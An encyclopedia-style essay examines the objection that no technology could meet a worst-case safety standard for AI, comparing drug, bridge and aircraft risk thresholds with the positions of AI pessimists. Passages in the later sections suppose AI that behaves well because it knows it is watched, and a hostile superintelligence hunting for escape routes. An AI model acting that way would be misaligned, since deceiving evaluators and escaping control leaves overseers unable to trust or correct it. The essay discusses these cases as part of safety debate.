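# The objection that no technology or institution could meet a worst-case safety standard for AI

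## What is the objection, and who makes it?

A worst-case safety standard judges a technology by the worst it could do and ignores how it usually behaves. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether AI needs such a standard. Pessimists think advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe unless development changes course, and many of them want developers to show that a system is safe before they build or release it. Optimists think catastrophe is unlikely or manageable. Some optimists also object that pessimists hold AI to a standard that no bridge, drug, computer program or government has ever met. The economist Jason Furman (2024) made this objection when he asked regulators to compare AI "with humans, not to the Almighty".

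Written out in full, the objection has four premises and a conclusion.

1. No technology or institution meets a no-failure-route standard, under which a regulator approves a system only if no possible path to catastrophe remains.
2. Critics of AI demand that standard for AI.
3. A standard that nobody can meet works as a ban.
4. A ban on AI would cost more than it saves, or would single AI out unfairly.

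Therefore the critics should drop the demand.

This argument is a reconstruction, because the people who make the objection usually state only two or three of its premises and leave the rest implicit. The premise about what critics demand is a factual claim, and the argument fails against any critic who demands less. The last premise gives two separate grounds, cost and unfairness. How people treat bridges matters only to the charge of unfairness, which a consistent pessimist could answer by proposing equally strict rules for other technologies that might kill everyone.

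### Four standards and one medicine

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from people using "safe" for several different rules. To compare these rules, suppose 10,000 patients take a new heart attack drug in a year-long trial. The drug prevents 50 deaths but causes one patient to die of liver failure.

Under a *no-failure-route standard*, the regulator refuses the drug because there is a way the pill can lead to a death, and would have to refuse it even if nobody had died. If the true death rate is *p*, a trial of *n* patients passes without a death with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* reaches about 3/*n*. A trial of 10,000 patients with no deaths is therefore still consistent with a death rate of roughly 3 in 10,000. A larger trial lowers that figure but never to zero. The standard does not allow for this residual risk, the danger that remains after all precautions.

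A *risk ceiling* permits the drug if the company shows that the probability of a stated harm is below a stated number. Suppose the ceiling is one drug-caused death per 1,000 patients a year. One death among 10,000 patients gives an upper bound on the risk of a little under 5 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, so the drug passes. If the ceiling were one in 10,000, the drug would fail on the same evidence, and the company would have to test more patients or develop a safer drug. The rule doesn't count benefits, so a hay fever tablet with the same safety record would also pass. Akash Wasil and colleagues propose this kind of rule for AI in *Affirmative safety* (2024), modelled on high-risk industries where the developer has to show that risks stay under a threshold.

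A risk ceiling can be so low that it is practically zero. In their encyclopedia entry for Econlib, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky discuss an American limit for industrial pollutants of one extra death per million people over a lifetime of exposure. They trace it to officials' search for a number "essentially equivalent to zero", and point out that the average person runs about that risk of dying every hour. An objector can therefore fairly complain about some risk ceilings too, but that complaint is about how low the number is and has to be argued separately for each ceiling.

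Under a *benefit-risk standard*, the regulator weighs the 50 deaths the drug prevents against the one it causes, and approves it. The hay fever tablet now fails because it saves nobody. Furman wants this standard for AI. He writes that regulators should count the harm of slower AI development, such as cancer deaths from delayed drug discovery, as well as the harm AI might do.

*Reasonable care* is a legal rule about conduct. After the patient's death, a court considers whether the company ran the trials that a competent manufacturer would have run, followed up early signs of liver damage and warned doctors. If it did all this, the family may lose the case even though the drug killed their relative. A company that hid evidence of liver damage can lose even if its drug saved fifty times as many people as it killed.

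None of these definitions settles whether the burden of proof is on the developer to show safety or on the critic to show danger. A regulator can keep a drug off the market until the company proves that its benefits outweigh its harms, or leave it on sale until somebody proves that they don't. People on both sides conflate requiring the developer to make the case for safety with requiring the developer to exclude every harm.

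### What "unmeetable" means

When objectors say that no developer could meet the standard, they may mean that meeting it is impossible in principle, impossible with present knowledge, or too expensive for any one developer.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that a general-purpose AI model cannot, even in principle, be made impossible to misuse. Howard compares a model to a computer or a pen, and notes that nobody can make a computer that is useless for writing a blackmail email. He concludes that the only way to ensure nobody misuses a model is to let nobody use it directly and to offer the public a narrow service instead. That would leave the full model in the hands of a few companies, an imbalance of power that he considers more dangerous than the misuse. He would regulate use through liability, as the law does with other tools, and require disclosure when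 someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. His argument works against a demand for guaranteed safety, which is how he reads a 2023 white paper on frontier AI regulation that discusses government involvement to "ensure" that such models serve the public interest. A regulator who wanted only to make the worst misuse rare could accept that general-purpose tools can always be misused.

The claim about present knowledge was stated most clearly in a forum exchange. *Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023) proposed that companies should have to prove their models safe beyond a reasonable doubt, instead of auditors having to prove them dangerous. One commenter replied that people who want a ban should say so. When a defender of the proposal answered that it seemed quite different from a ban, the commenter responded that nobody knows what a proof of safety for a model would look like,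 so a rule enforced as written "will in fact be a full ban on AI development". A softer version might be no better. Companies might file a six-thousand-page "proof" that only firms with compliance departments could produce, or prove something narrow that has little bearing on safety, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "prove". Criminal trials require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and juries convict on much less than certainty. Another reader suggested "burden of evidence" instead, and guessed that in practice a company would report how much effort it had spent attacking its own model without finding a problem. But the commenter's practical point holds with either wording. Akash conceded in a footnote that researchers did not yet have a concrete answer about what evidence would be enough, and suggested a near-complete understanding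 of how a model reaches its decisions as one possibility. If no evidence available today would be enough, the rule would halt development until such evidence exists. The commenter also accepted that the rule would make sense in a world where people already knew some types of model to be safe, which makes the impossibility temporary.

Cost is the oldest of these complaints. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, wrote that proving that no harm will occur is "extremely expensive", because the developer has to rule out an endless series of hypotheticals. Small producers drop out first, while the large organisations that can afford the proof remain.

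What it means to say that an unmeetable standard works as a ban therefore depends on why the standard can't be met. If meeting it is impossible in principle, the ban is permanent. If only knowledge is lacking, it is a conditional prohibition, a ban that ends when stated conditions are met, and the losses it causes depend on how long the research takes. If the obstacle is money, the rule bans small developers and raises costs for big ones, so an objector who proves only this has not shown that AI development would stop.

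### From nuclear power to AI

Wildavsky wrote that letter to defend his earlier essay, also from 1979, called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had just overheated and released radioactive gas, and he wanted to explain why the accident did not refute him. He thought his opponents had replaced trial and error with a new rule, "No trials without guarantees against error". People learn by making mistakes and correcting them, so a society that forbids mistakes also prevents learning. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He also believed the critics had assumed from the start that nuclear power should go and had picked a standard that would get rid of it, rather than drawing the rule from what happened at the reactor.

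He contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means finding and preventing dangers before they occur. Resilience means keeping enough wealth, knowledge and variety to recover from dangers nobody foresaw. Money spent guarding against every conceivable harm can't be spent on recovery, and the spending pushes production into a few large organisations that all fail in the same way. He argued that accidents therefore become rarer, but the ones that still happen become catastrophic.

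People who borrow from Wildavsky tend to leave out his concessions. He wanted a balance between anticipation and resilience, with anticipation reserved for "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils. He would also have limited nuclear power if it had seemed likely to dominate the energy supply, because relying on one source destroys the variety that recovery needs. Both concessions matter for AI, which its developers expect to spread into everything. Resilience also requires that some people survive the disaster.

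The same pattern of argument appeared in AI policy well before chatbots. In *Counterpoint*, an essay for the *Communications of the ACM*, O'Sullivan and Thierer (2018) contrasted the precautionary principle, by which they meant limits or bans set in advance, with "permissionless innovation", where the state lets developers go ahead and steps in after harm occurs. Their example of misguided precaution was a drug regulator that holds back new medicines until companies can prove them almost entirely safe, while patients who might have lived die out of public view. They wanted permission to be the default for AI, but made an exception for a class of cases that might need more serious control, including "killer robots" and "other existential threats". Those cases were a minor part of the debate in 2018 and are now most of it. An optimist who cites the essay against today's pessimists is therefore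 applying it to the one class of cases they exempted.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the best-known analogy for the objection in 2023. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. 21st Century Chronicle reported him adding that turbojets became "incredibly reliable and safe" and that he expected the same of AI. According to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*, he later told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. On Twitter he extended the argument to institutions, saying that nobody simply "solves" safety for cars, rockets or human societies, because reliability comes from continual refinement.

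The turbojet comparison depends on what is known now. It counts against writing detailed rules for a machine whose design nobody knows, and it gets weaker as the design becomes clear. LeCun would say it is still too early for such rules. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he had no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but thought the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs first. Someone who believes that existing methods will get there could fully accept the comparison and conclude that it is time to write the certification rules.

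### Iteration as the alternative

An optimist who persuades critics not to demand proof in advance must still explain what will make AI safe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay published by their company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the usual answer. Engineers build a version, try it in the real world, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next one. Cars, planes and electricity all became much safer that way.

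Barnett and colleagues were replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that trial and error can't work for superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers can only test their ideas while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas must then work on the first try once it is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They describe a long continuum between a powerless agent and one that could take over the world, and they place Microsoft somewhere in the middle because nobody can easily switch the company off, but it can't easily conquer the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle region, where people can watch them misbehave and correct them. As evidence they cite the models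 from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which they say became far more controllable because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them.

The continuum makes it likely that there will be time between weak systems and strong ones. But the faults that matter may not appear in that time, and a patch that works on a system unable to resist correction may not work on one that can. The GPT record is weak evidence on either point, because its lessons come from models that OpenAI could retrain at will. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with an analogy to dragons, which will roast their keepers at maturity however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows how much slow growth would help their keepers. That is true, but it doesn't settle what carries over from weak systems to strong ones.

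Iterative development doesn't determine which safety standard should apply. Drug companies also improve their products version by version, but a regulator can refuse each one.

### A different claim from "the risk is small"

LeCun thinks the danger is remote and the demand for safety in advance is misguided. These are separate views, and some people hold only the second. The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* urges friends of technology to stop dismissing the risks, which it says are real, and to help solve them. It also warns against an agency that demands "proof of safety before approval", because AI could then end up like nuclear power, "where nothing gets approved and progress stalls for decades". Its preferred model is the American approach to self-driving cars, with cautious release in small steps. Dean Ball, lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, also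 takes the prospect of early superintelligence seriously but opposes most current proposals for governing it, according to the summary of *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*.

Someone can also agree that it is absurd to require AI, or anything else, to have no possible route to failure, and still want nobody to build a given system. If they put its chance of causing a catastrophe at one in ten, it would fail even a standard that allowed a chance of up to one in a hundred.

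## Do those who warn about AI demand a guarantee?

The objection's second premise is that critics of AI demand a system with no possible path to catastrophe. Their published standards vary widely. A few writers insist on complete safety, while one of the best-known pessimists would accept an AI with an almost even chance of killing a billion people.

### Better than even odds

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, Eliezer Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. AGI means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Before the list, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for absolute certainty that the AI won't kill everyone, or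 for "provable" alignment, where alignment means giving an AI goals that its makers would endorse.

Taken alone, that is laxer than any of the rules in the medicine example. A system with a 49% chance of killing all eight billion people would pass, although the expected death toll would be nearly four billion. Yudkowsky accepts such odds because he thinks the alternative is near-certain extinction. In 2022 he believed that the world couldn't simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and five more groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. The AGI he would accept has to be strong enough to stop the others. This is a benefit-risk judgement in an emergency, so it doesn't show what he would accept if governments could enforce a halt, which he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, have since urged them to do.

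He also thinks almost all the difficulty lies in getting from certain death to any real chance of survivors, and that whoever managed that could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

In 2022, Soares used the same threshold to define a "safe" AGI and pointed out that this definition doesn't require proof or certainty. He doubted that researchers would ever prove much about such systems. He also rejected the precautionary principle, which he took to mean refusing every risk even when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. He wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

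Soares's reason for being content with 50% comes from computer science. Suppose a circuit uses random numbers and answers a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time. If it is run 10,000 times with fresh random numbers, the majority answer is right about 98% of the time. With 40,000 runs, the majority is wrong about three times in 100,000. The hard part is getting from a coin flip to 51%, because repetition can then make the answer much more reliable. Soares thinks AGI is similar, in that a team that can push the risk of mass death below one half, in a system powerful enough to matter, must already understand most of what it needs to push the risk much lower.

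The circuit comparison is loose because majority voting works only when the errors in different runs are independent, whereas a team that misunderstands its AI will build the same mistake into every copy. So Soares also has to claim that a single body of knowledge makes the difference between near-certain failure and reasonable safety. That could be true, but if safety depends on many small discoveries, a team might get stuck at 40%. Either way, the second premise is false of Soares.

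### The cliff and the seatbelts

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in the online answers that accompany their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they answer "No" to *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because a proof describes a mathematical model and the real machine may differ from the model. Their example is the "rowhammer" attack on computer memory. Someone could prove, from the circuit diagram and the theory of transistors, that no program can change a certain memory cell. An attacker can still change it by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs it electromagnetically. They say that even if a proof were possible, it probably wouldn't be worth the effort, and they approve of society taking justified risks.

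They give no number for what counts as "justified", but they argue that the danger is far from borderline. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, rather than one with faulty seatbelts. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* explains the book's title with a similar analogy. Someone who sees a friend about to drink poison shouts "You'll die!", even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him.

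Other writing from MIRI is less careful. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the institute's technical governance team, propose an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development until it "can proceed without these risks". The risks they list include extinction, misuse by malicious actors and geopolitical instability. Taken literally, that wording allows no residual risk. It is probably shorthand, given what Yudkowsky and Soares have written, but an objector who quotes it isn't inventing the demand.

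### Very low but not zero

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

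Neither condition sets a numerical limit on risk. The first is compatible with some risk, since scientists can agree that a vaccine is safe while knowing that it will harm a few people. The second isn't a safety standard, since the public could reject a harmless system or accept a dangerous one.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained why he had signed the statement. He wants the risks of everyone dying and of people losing control over the future to be very low before anyone builds superintelligence: "Not zero, but far lower than it is now or will be soon." He doesn't think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He writes that people reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things, because not building it also has large downsides.

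Dean Ball objected to what he called the "until proven safe" issue, though the Statement doesn't use the word "proven". He said he would have kept silent about a demand never to build superintelligence, but the condition worried him because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the Statement. He had imagined that the drafters included the condition to win over people like Ball. Ball later debated the Statement with the physicist Max Tegmark in *Superintelligence*, an episode published by The Cognitive Revolution.

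Ball misquoted the text, but he found a real gap in it. Scientists need some kind of evidence to reach a consensus about a machine nobody has built, and the Statement doesn't specify any. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the two conditions. The reader had moral panics in mind, so the objection applies mainly to public buy-in, which inventors have rarely waited for.

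### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, also signed the Statement, and he does propose numbers. Whitworth (2025) reports in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* that Russell argues that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which PC Gamer covered in *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he put the figure nearer one in 100 million per year and compared it with the background risk from asteroids.

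With eight billion people alive, an extinction risk of one in 100 million a year amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. That looks strict next to Yudkowsky's coin flip, but it is lenient if the ceiling should shrink in proportion to the harm. If a meltdown would kill 10,000 people, extinction would kill 800,000 times as many, so a meltdown ceiling of one in ten million a year would imply an extinction ceiling of about one in eight trillion. The nuclear figure also varies between Russell's interviews. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives the tolerable risk of a meltdown as one in a million a year, ten times higher, but the extinction figure is still one in 100 million. The extinction figure therefore looks like a judgement about what people would tolerate, with asteroids as the reference point, rather than a calculation from reactor rules.

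His estimates of how far AI exceeds the ceiling vary even more. He told Whitworth that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies an extinction risk of about one in 1,000. Two months later, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said "a factor of 10 to 50 million", which fits a risk of 10% to 50%. The larger multiple compares a yearly ceiling with estimates that seem to cover the technology's whole future. Spreading a 10% risk over 20 years gives roughly 0.5% a year, still 500,000 times the ceiling. If those estimates are even roughly right, small changes to the ceiling would not bring AI under it.

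Russell proposes a limit on risk that developers would have to prove they meet. NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world* reports that he asked governments at an AI summit to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. In September 2026, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he described "a barrier across the track" that developers may cross only after demonstrating the necessary safety properties, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. He says he wants AI to be treated as other dangerous products already are.

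But Russell doesn't always talk in probabilities. He also told Whitworth that superintelligence is like a plane that the whole world boards and that never lands. It "has to work perfectly for ever", and nobody should board without being "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". Passengers could be sure that everyone had done their job and still face a small risk of a crash, but a requirement to work perfectly for ever allows no risk. Objectors who cite the plane and defenders who cite one in 100 million are both quoting Russell accurately.

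### Those who do ask for near-perfection

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closest to the critic the objection describes. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, never "100% safe AI", and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, which he co-wrote, gives the reasoning. To control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both explanations and predictions. They can't explain the choices of present systems, and they couldn't predict the particular steps a superintelligence would take even if they knew its goals.

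An AI's unpredictability is a bigger obstacle to guaranteeing safety than to showing that the risk is below a set ceiling. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict with great confidence who will win. Similarly, someone might be unable to foresee what an AI will do and still have good grounds for thinking a disaster very unlikely. Yampolskiy's conclusion therefore depends on the 100% standard as well as on unpredictability. He accepts the objection's premise that the standard can't be met, at least for superintelligence. He concludes that people shouldn't build it, while optimists conclude that critics should drop the standard.

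Tam Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, goes further in an opinion essay for Scientific American, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He writes that "we can't accept probabilistic solutions", because a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small. When Hunt raised the need for essentially perfect solutions with Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, Leike answered that in the real world there is no "perfect", only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that the bar depends on how the technology develops. Hunt then asked what would happen if AI began improving itself explosively before anyone had a strong solution, and Leike replied that Hunt already knew the answer.

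Leike had refused to demand perfection, but he hadn't promised that OpenAI would reach "good enough" in time. Yampolskiy was also milder than Hunt. He agreed that every solution would be probabilistic, but thought safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which he considered better than nothing. Hunt thought it would rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. By then both had stopped talking about perfection and were arguing about how likely success was.

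Some academic work also uses strict language. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure as "presumptively unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise". The word "exhaustive" makes this presumption hard to rebut. Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose AI, because the range of possible inputs is unlimited, so on a literal reading nobody could ever complete the analysis.

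In practice, he proposes a more modest standard: the more severe and less reversible the potential harm, the stronger the evidence for a safety claim should be, and outsiders should be able to check it. He mentions aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but only as an analogy, since AI has no comparable failure data. His code governs what researchers may claim and does not certify systems. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, he found that nine discussed their limitations and none cited an independent test of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are thin evidence about a whole field, but they suggest that researchers could supply a good deal of ordinary evidence before anyone needs to argue about exhaustive analysis.

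### A forecast and a rule

Many of these exchanges go wrong because the same warning can be read as a forecast or as a rule. "One overlooked route is enough to kill us" could mean that somebody will probably overlook a route, or that developers must close every route before proceeding.

Suppose a hostile superintelligence has 100 possible ways to kill everyone and will use any that its builders leave open. If they block each one with 99% reliability, and their failures are independent, the chance that they block all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Disaster is then more likely than not, and a pessimist can say so without demanding perfection. If the builders improve to 99.99% per route, their chance of blocking them all rises to 99%. That system would meet Yudkowsky's 2022 threshold but not Russell's ceiling, because Russell considers a 1% risk far too high. Someone who holds the rule would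 refuse the system at any reliability short of 100%.

When an optimist mistakes a prediction that AI will cause disaster for a demand for a guarantee that it won't, the optimist replies that no bridge could meet that standard. This doesn't answer the prediction, because engineers don't expect their bridges to fall down. Pessimists make the opposite mistake when they predict disaster and then, asked for evidence, reply that it can't be ruled out. They have switched from making a prediction to demanding a guarantee. Asking them how low the risk would have to be reveals the switch. Yudkowsky and Russell have both answered that question with a number.

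Hunt's argument makes the two meanings harder to separate. An intelligent adversary looks for a bridge's one weak point, which bad weather rarely hits. If a superintelligence wants to escape and can find every hole, any hole makes failure nearly certain, and the forecast amounts to the rule. But this assumes a hostile AI, and alignment researchers are trying to build one that doesn't look for holes. If they succeed, they deal with all 100 routes at once, and if they fail, all 100 may be open, so the routes are not independent. The risk therefore depends mostly on how likely the builders are to get the AI's goals right, and we learn little by counting routes.

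A forecast needs evidence, just as a safety claim does. A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven and says it depends on three open questions. Unlike the objection about impossible standards, that criticism addresses what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

### When a lenient number is strict in practice

An optimist can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that a critic who would settle for a 50% risk, or for one in 100 million, has to say what evidence would show that a system meets that standard. If nothing a developer could learn before deployment would count, the lenient standard rules out as many systems as a demand for perfection would.

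Yudkowsky's own arguments are open to this reply. He holds that the first dangerous system has to work on the first try, and in the MIRI essay he warns that some problems may not appear at all in weaker systems. One such problem is deception, where an AI behaves well because it knows its developers are watching.

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 99% chance that a new system is dangerous, which is odds of 99 to 1. By Bayes' rule, passing a test divides those odds by a factor equal to how many times more likely a safe system is to pass than a dangerous one. To bring the risk below 50%, the developer needs results with a combined factor of more than 99. Meeting Russell's threshold of one in 100 million would take a factor of about ten billion. But if a deceptive system passes every test that a safe one passes, the factor is 1. The critic would still put the risk at 99% after a thousand passes,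 so the developer could meet neither threshold.

Russell's ceiling is also hard to verify. By the same arithmetic as in the drug trial, showing from a clean record alone that the yearly risk is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million years of operation, summed over all systems. In the testimony reported by PC Gamer, Russell said it is very difficult to put a figure on the extinction risk, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. If the burden of proof is on the developer, a risk that nobody can measure counts as too high.

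So the rejoinder shows that some critics with moderate standards would refuse every advanced system a company could offer today, but not that they want a guarantee. They would refuse because they think good behaviour in weak or supervised systems is little evidence of how powerful ones will behave. This is a factual claim that could be false, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu think it is, citing the record of released models. Evidence other than behaviour might also satisfy these critics. If researchers could read an AI's aims from its internal workings, a deceptive system would have to get past the inspection as well as the test, so passing both would be stronger evidence of safety.

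Yudkowsky doesn't regard the problem as insoluble either. He imagines a textbook from 100 years in the future that contains the simple methods that really work, and thinks that people who had it could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also accepts that researchers could deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in the laboratory early enough to study it, though he doubts that they would anticipate every kind that matters. An optimist who makes the rejoinder therefore has to argue that tests on weak systems are informative. The pessimist has to describe a result that would change their mind, because developers can't work towards a threshold without knowing what would meet it.

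## How safe must a bridge, an aircraft or a drug be?

Bridge engineers, aircraft makers and drug companies work towards published safety thresholds, so their rules are a good test of the objection's first premise, that no technology meets a standard that rules out every route to failure. The premise is true of bridges, aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. But regulators in these fields also want a lot of evidence before any of these goes into use.

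### Bridges

Nobody knows exactly how strong a finished beam is, or how heavy the heaviest traffic on it will be. Engineers treat both as random quantities and work out how likely the load is to exceed the strength. They express the result as a *reliability index*, β. For a strength and a load that are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues (2007), in *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code*, give the formula

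β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load).

The probability of failure is then Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Suppose a beam's strength averages 15 and the heaviest load it will carry averages 8, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.2. The margin averages 7, and its standard deviation is √(2.56 + 1.44) = 2. Their ratio, β, is 3.5, so the probability of failure, Φ(−β), is about 2.3 in 10,000. The average strength is nearly twice the average heaviest load, but a weak beam can still meet an unusually heavy load. If strength and load were each twice as variable, with the same averages, β would drop to 1.75 and the probability of failure would rise to 4%. Adding steel raises β and lowers the probability of failure, but never to zero.

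The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which publishes the specifications for US highway bridges, sets a target reliability index (β) of 3.5. According to AASHTO (2010), that means a 2 in 10,000 probability of failure over a 75-year design life, or 2.7 in a million per year.

European engineers use a stricter target where a failure would do more harm. An annex to the European code, *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), recommends these minimum values:

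| Consequences of failure | Typical structure | β over 50 years | Probability of failure over 50 years | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Farm buildings, greenhouses | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 | The designer |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 | Other people, under the organisation's own procedures |
| High | Grandstands, large concert halls | 4.3 | 9 in a million | A separate organisation |

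For anything more serious, the annex has no target, and engineers have to consider each structure individually. A 2023 edition has replaced this version, though according to *Eurocode* (2002) British builders still use the old one during the changeover.

The American target of 3.5 and the European target of 3.8 cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. The European one-year target for the medium class is 4.7, which means a 1.3 in a million chance of failure per year, about half the American figure.

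None of these probabilities predicts how many bridges will fall down. The European code's drafters call them "notional" and use them to compare designs. They apply to single structural members. Dennis Mertz explains in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008) that when one girder in a typical bridge starts to give way, the deck shifts its load to the neighbouring girders, so the bridge is much less likely to fail than any one girder. Kulicki and colleagues add that many girders are stronger than the calculation assumes, because engineers sized them to meet some other requirement, such as limiting cracks.

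Other omissions make the figures too optimistic. The figures leave out human error, and JCSS's *Target Reliability*, from an international committee on structural safety, likewise assumes that supervision will prevent gross mistakes. The American calculation also assumes that maintenance preserves the original strength and that trucks get no heavier. In 2007 a motorway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed and killed 13 people. The reliability index does not cover either of the problems that federal investigators found. The bridge's designers had made some connecting plates about half as thick as they should have been, and later repairs had added weight.

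The American target came from existing bridges rather than from a theory of acceptable risk. Mertz reports that the code's developers analysed a sample of bridges built to the older rules, found an average failure probability of about 2 in 10,000 per member, and made that the target. For some short bridges the probability was 6 in 100, yet nobody considered them unsafe. He concludes that the level of safety is "still relatively subjective". JCSS instead derives its targets from cost-benefit analysis.

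Actual designs can also be more or less safe than the target. Kulicki and colleagues calculated β for 124 real and hypothetical bridges by drawing random loads and strengths and counting failures. A 1970 box-girder bridge in Tennessee had a β of 2.82, or about 240 failures in 100,000, while a 20-foot concrete slab had a β of 4.09, or about 2 in 100,000. In Europe, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that the safety factors some countries had chosen for buildings left structural members below the European target.

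Bridge codes set a maximum acceptable risk, which is fairly high in places. An optimist is right that no bridge is guaranteed to be safe, but the designer has to do the safety calculations before construction, and for a concert hall someone outside the firm should check them.

### Aircraft

For large aircraft, American and European regulators start from *failure conditions*, which are dangerous states that one or more faults can produce, such as the loss of all flight controls. A catastrophic condition, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives this figure for critical functions such as flight control.

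The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition, not to the overall chance of a crash. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted all of an aircraft's systems together to cause fewer than one fatal accident in ten million flight hours. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident, and divided the target rate by 100 to get the limit for each. The target excludes most other causes of accidents, such as a pilot flying a working aircraft into a mountain.

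The training company Sassofia (2024) describes an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. If 5,000 aircraft of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 375 million hours in all. A condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.4 times on average in that time, which roughly fits the description. But if all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about 37 accidents. Real systems are usually well below the limit, but a manufacturer could comply with the rule and still expect some of its aircraft to crash.

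No manufacturer can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by test flights alone, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. This is only correct if the systems fail independently, so engineers also have to look for common causes, such as a fire that would destroy both.

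One requirement does resemble a worst-case standard. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Combinations of failures that would cause a catastrophe are still allowed if they are improbable enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also makes exceptions to the single-failure rule. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA circular on how manufacturers can comply, lists several that are covered by separate rules, including engine discs that burst and throw out fragments.

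Another exception, which matters more for AI, covers emergency evacuation equipment. Evacuations differ so much that nobody can calculate the probability that a failed slide or light will lead to deaths, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An optimist can cite this against the idea that a risk nobody can measure must count as too high. A pessimist can reply that an evacuation slide isn't the source of the danger to passengers, and that a faulty one can harm only the people on board.

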